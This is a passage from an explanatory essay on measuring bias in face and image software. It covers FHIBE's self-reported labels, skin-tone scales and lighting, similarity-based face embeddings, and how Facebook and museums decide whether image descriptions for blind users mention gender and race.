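FHIBE's questions about pronouns and ancestry avoid some problems but create others. A non-binary person may use "she", so pronouns don't always indicate gender. A black American could reasonably choose Africa, the Americas or both as a region of ancestry. The answers also don't record how an employer would see the person, so FHIBE is of little use for studying discrimination based on ascribed race.

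FHIBE did much more to obtain consent than FairFace, which used photographs from Flickr. Participants had to be adults, and they signed a form explaining how others would use their pictures and personal details. They can withdraw at any time and keep their payment, and Sony has promised to replace the pictures of anyone who withdraws, where possible. The median payment was 12 times the local minimum wage. The researchers used an image generator to paint over bystanders and details such as licence plates, then checked every picture by hand.

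According to *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet* (Hutiri and Hoag, 2025), participants had to pass a short English test and could not live in mainland China or in four American states, including California and Texas. Of the pictures, 44.7% came from Africa and only 4.4% from Europe.

Self-reports can also be false because contributors may lie. Hutiri and Hoag state that the team accepted answers about pronouns and age because it had no way to check them. Some contributors seem to have submitted pictures of strangers to collect the payment, and the researchers removed 3,848 suspicious images. They then searched by hand for a random 400 of the remaining people and found 14 of them (3.5%) online. A picture that is already online may still have been submitted by the person in it, but otherwise its "self-reported" ancestry came from someone else. Xiang and colleagues suspect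 that fair pay made fraud more tempting, especially because suppliers offered more for groups that were hard to recruit.

In tests with the finished collection, the researchers gave CLIP a choice of gender-related descriptions. It chose a gender-neutral one for 69% of people who use "he" and 38% of those who use "she". It often misgendered people with unconventional hairstyles, such as long-haired people who use "he". Participants had reported their own pronouns, so these errors conflicted with what people said about themselves, not just with a paid worker's label.

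The detailed descriptions also helped explain some errors. Three systems for checking whether two photographs show the same person were less accurate for people who use "she", which the researchers traced to how much their hairstyles varied between pictures. A developer could therefore make the software less sensitive to hair instead of collecting more women's faces. In another test, one face detector missed more people who use "he", partly because many of them were bald.

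Collecting such detailed labels limited the size of FHIBE. The dataset has 1,234 combinations of age group, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone, and half of them have nine pictures or fewer. With nine pictures, one mistake changes the measured accuracy for that combination by 11 percentage points.

Sony paid nearly $308,500 for 28,703 pictures, most of which it rejected, and about $450,000 more for checks, legal work and a data platform. That is roughly $74 for each picture it kept, excluding the salaries of the 25 researchers, engineers and managers on the project. Even at the basic price of $10.75 a picture, matching the 400 million pictures OpenAI used to train CLIP would cost $4.3 billion. FHIBE's terms also forbid developers to train models on it, except for methods that detect or reduce bias. For now, self-reports are realistic for testing software but not for training it on the scale developers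 are used to.

### Measuring skin tone

Some researchers replace racial labels with a visible trait, such as skin tone. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru classified people by skin type because they considered racial labels too unstable. They used the Fitzpatrick scale, which has six types and originally described how skin reacts to ultraviolet light. The newer Monk scale has ten tones and is based on how skin looks.

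Matias, Lobo and colleagues (2026), in *Skin Tone in the Wild*, applied the Monk scale to 42,313 photographs of 3,564 people from existing collections, including FairFace. One annotator graded everyone. To check the grades, two others independently graded 1,000 of the people, 100 for each tone. On average, two annotators chose the same tone for 38.8% of people and came within one step for 88%.

Two people who chose tones at random would match 10% of the time and come within one step 28% of the time. The annotators did far better, so the scale works as a rough measure, though a single grade is uncertain by at least one step. Because the tones have an order, unlike racial labels, the size of a mistake can be measured in steps. If an auditor counts tones 1 to 5 as light and 6 to 10 as dark, a one-step disagreement can change the group only for people graded 5 or 6.

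Lighting is a more serious problem. Matias and colleagues warn that someone with the darkest tone can look like tone 3 under intense light. Many researchers have computed skin tone directly from pixels with a formula called the individual typology angle:

angle = arctan((L* − 50) ÷ b*) × 180 ÷ π

Here L* is lightness, from 0 to 100, and b* measures how yellow or blue a colour is. A higher angle means lighter skin. Suppose a cheek has a lightness of 60 and a b* of 15, which gives an angle of 34°. If a brighter lamp raises the lightness to 70, the same cheek has an angle of 53°, and if a dim room lowers it to 45, the angle is −18°. The formula also leaves out the balance of red and green, which Matias and colleagues blame for systematic errors.

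To reduce the effect of lighting, Matias and colleagues gave each person a single skin tone grade for all their pictures. Annotators had reference faces in normal and poor light to compare against, and were told not to infer tone from race. A network trained on these grades came within one step of the annotated grade about 90% of the time, with extra weight for rare tones, on people who were not in its training data. Some earlier software had a reported accuracy of 99%, but they think this was partly because pictures of the same people were in both the training and test sets.

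The labels in this test came mainly from one annotator, so the 90% measures agreement with that person's judgement. In FHIBE, people described how their own skin looked in a picture, and Sony's experts did the same. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between the two was 0.53 for one supplier's pictures and 0.48 for another's, according to the supplementary tables of *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*. For facial hair, it was 0.94 and 0.96. Skin tone had the lowest agreement of any feature compared, even though the skin tone scale had only six options.

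Skin tone also differs from race. A man from southern India and a man from Nigeria may have the same skin tone, and two sisters of the same race may have different ones. Xiang and colleagues compared software's performance across groups in FHIBE and found much larger gaps when they defined the groups by both skin tone and ancestry than when they used only one.

Part of that result is arithmetic, because splitting groups into smaller ones can widen the gap between the best and worst averages but never narrow it. Suppose software makes errors on 4% of light-skinned people and 6% of dark-skinned people. If the dark-skinned group consists of two equal halves with error rates of 3% and 9%, dividing it by ancestry increases the largest gap from two points to six. The division would still be worthwhile, since an audit by skin tone alone would miss the half with the 9% error rate.

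### Comparing faces without naming groups

Researchers can also collect judgements about faces without using categories. In *A View From Somewhere*, Andrews, Joniak and Xiang (2023) showed people three faces at a time and asked which looked least like the other two. They collected 638,180 answers about 4,921 faces from 1,645 Mechanical Turk workers.

A network then learned to represent each face as a list of non-negative numbers. To compare two faces, it multiplies each number in one list by the matching number in the other and adds up the results. If two of three faces are very similar, the third is likely to be the odd one out. The softmax formula converts the similarities of the three pairs into each face's probability of being the odd one out.

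| Pair | Similarity | e^similarity | Odd one out | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2.0 | 7.39 | C | 0.63 |
| A and C | 1.0 | 2.72 | B | 0.23 |
| B and C | 0.5 | 1.65 | A | 0.14 |

Training adjusted the lists until these probabilities fitted people's choices as well as possible. The trained network needed only 22 numbers for each face. Andrews and colleagues sorted the faces by each number in turn and asked other people to describe what changed. Some numbers corresponded to "male", "female", "black", "white", "East Asian", "South Asian", "elderly" and "young", and others to a wide face, a smile or balding.

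Familiar categories therefore reappeared even though nobody had supplied them to the network. This is good evidence that people notice race, gender and age when they compare faces, but it partly reflects how the researchers chose the faces. To get a varied set, they estimated ethnicity with FairFace's network, took gender and age from existing crowdsourced labels, and drew equally from 56 groups. Because the faces varied so much in these traits, people had more reason to notice them.

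With this method, the researchers could also measure the best accuracy possible from the pictures alone, a limit that is usually unknown. They showed each of 1,000 new sets of three faces to between 22 and 25 people. A model that always gave the most common answer would have matched 65.5% of the individual answers. A version of the network that also learned how much weight each worker gave to each feature equalled or exceeded that figure, because it had information about the observer as well as the face.

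The numbers improve on labels by allowing for degrees. A face can score fairly high for both "black" and "white", or low for everything. But the numbers still describe only how observers see a face. An auditor who found that software made more mistakes with faces that scored high on one number would also need to name that number before most people could understand the result.

Computer-generated people have no self-identified category for an observer to contradict. *Organizing Unstructured Image Collections using Natural Language* (2024) describes a method that finds ways to group a collection of pictures without being given a list of categories. The researchers used it on generated pictures of people in various occupations and found ten ways to group the pictures for each occupation. They measured bias by how unevenly the pictures were spread among the groups, so a strong bias would put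 nearly all of them in one group.

The method agreed with human judges on the direction of bias 72.3% of the time. Its estimates of the bias's strength differed from theirs by an average of 0.14 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also found biases that earlier studies had not looked for and that a fixed list of races and genders would have missed. Because it often disagreed with the judges about direction, it is better suited to finding possible problems than to measuring them.

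### Describing what people look like

Developers of software that describes pictures to blind people have to decide which words it should use. Blind people often use screen readers, programs that read out the text on a page, including any description attached to a picture. In 2016 Facebook began to generate these descriptions automatically. Hanley and colleagues reconstructed the company's policy from its research paper and public statements.

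Facebook had 30 people look through 200,000 photographs and choose three to ten prominent concepts for each. It took the 200 most common concepts and removed 103, leaving 97. It removed words for gender because it considered gender more complex and personal than what a photograph shows. It also removed vague words such as "young" and "happy", and concepts that were hard for software to learn, such as "landmark". "Baby", "child", "beard" and "jewelry" stayed on the list.

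The software mentioned a concept only if it was at least about 80% confident, or 98% confident for a few sensitive concepts, which Facebook indicated might include race. The company was cautious partly because blind users can't check a description against the picture, and a wrong one might lead them to make an embarrassing comment to a friend. Facebook also tried giving a confidence figure for each concept, but users found the figures cumbersome. It settled on starting every description with "Image may contain".

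The descriptions were often too sparse to be useful. An artist ran the software on a photograph of President Kennedy in his car just before his assassination and got "Ten people, car". By January 2021 Facebook had expanded the list to 1,200 concepts, but it didn't say whether its policy on gender or race had changed.

Hanley and colleagues compared Facebook's policy with the guidelines of the Museum of Contemporary Art in Chicago (MCA) and Cooper Hewitt, a design museum in New York. Museums have more time to write each description. The MCA had about 2,500 works, whereas Facebook's users uploaded 350 million pictures a day.

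| Subject | Facebook | Cooper Hewitt | MCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | Never named | Named if "clearly performed and/or verifiable" | Named if evident and verifiable |
| Race or ethnicity | Perhaps, with high confidence | Named if known and verified | Named if obvious and known |
| Skin tone | No stated policy | Described if clearly visible | Described if clearly visible |
| Age | "Baby" and "child", but not "young" | Described | Described |
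| Physical disability | No stated policy | Described | No stated policy |

Sina Bahram, an accessibility consultant who advised both museums, justified the distinction between skin colour and ethnicity by saying that people see skin colour but infer ethnicity. The guidelines don't completely separate the two, because Cooper Hewitt allows "black" and "white" when skin tone is obvious. A writer who means to describe only a colour may therefore name a race.

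Cynthia Bennett and colleagues interviewed 25 screen reader users who are Black, Indigenous, other people of colour, non-binary or transgender. Hanley and colleagues report that 24 of the 25 thought automatic descriptions would be more respectful if they described appearance instead of presuming identity. The participants suggested, for example, mentioning skin tone, hairstyle and clothing, and leaving out race and gender.

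Bennett's interviewees were in striking agreement, but they belonged to groups that software often describes wrongly, so blind people in general may not feel as strongly. In other research, blind users said they wanted to know the gender and race of people on social networks. Some of Bennett's interviewees also thought identity was worth mentioning when it was central to a picture's meaning.

Leaving identity out of image descriptions can be paternalistic. Sighted people constantly guess at gender and race from pictures, and a company that removes every clue has decided for blind people that they shouldn't. One of Bennett's interviewees argued that blind people "should be given comparable information" to what sighted people can see. Describing appearance partly provides this, because it lets blind users draw their own conclusions about identity or choose not to.

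Users' conclusions may be just as wrong as a classifier's. Suppose a set of photographs shows equal numbers of women and men, and 70% of the women and 7% of the men have long hair. A user who hears "person with long hair" and assumes a woman will be right 91% of the time, but will misgender every long-haired man. Hanley and colleagues point out that a sparse description makes this worse, because a single detail such as red nail polish takes on too much importance. A sighted person would also notice many smaller clues, which might suggest otherwise.

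Even so, the user's guess does less harm than a label from Facebook, because only that user holds it and a correction can change it. A published label can reach everyone who uses a screen reader, and the person pictured may discover it. The museum guidelines can also make a poor guess less likely, because a human writer can include several details and decide which matter.

Another option is to name the person in the picture. By 2021 Facebook was using face recognition to name people who had agreed to it. Hanley and colleagues suggest that a description could then add gender or other details from those people's profiles, replacing a guess with a self-identified category. This would work only for people who had given such details, and a name alone means little to a user who doesn't know the person. People might also feel they had to accept face recognition to avoid a wrong description.

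With chatbots that can process images, there is less need to decide in advance what a description should include. A blind user could hear a short description of someone's clothes and hair, then ask for more. But if the user asks whether the person is a woman, the model has to guess, describe the visible clues or refuse to answer.
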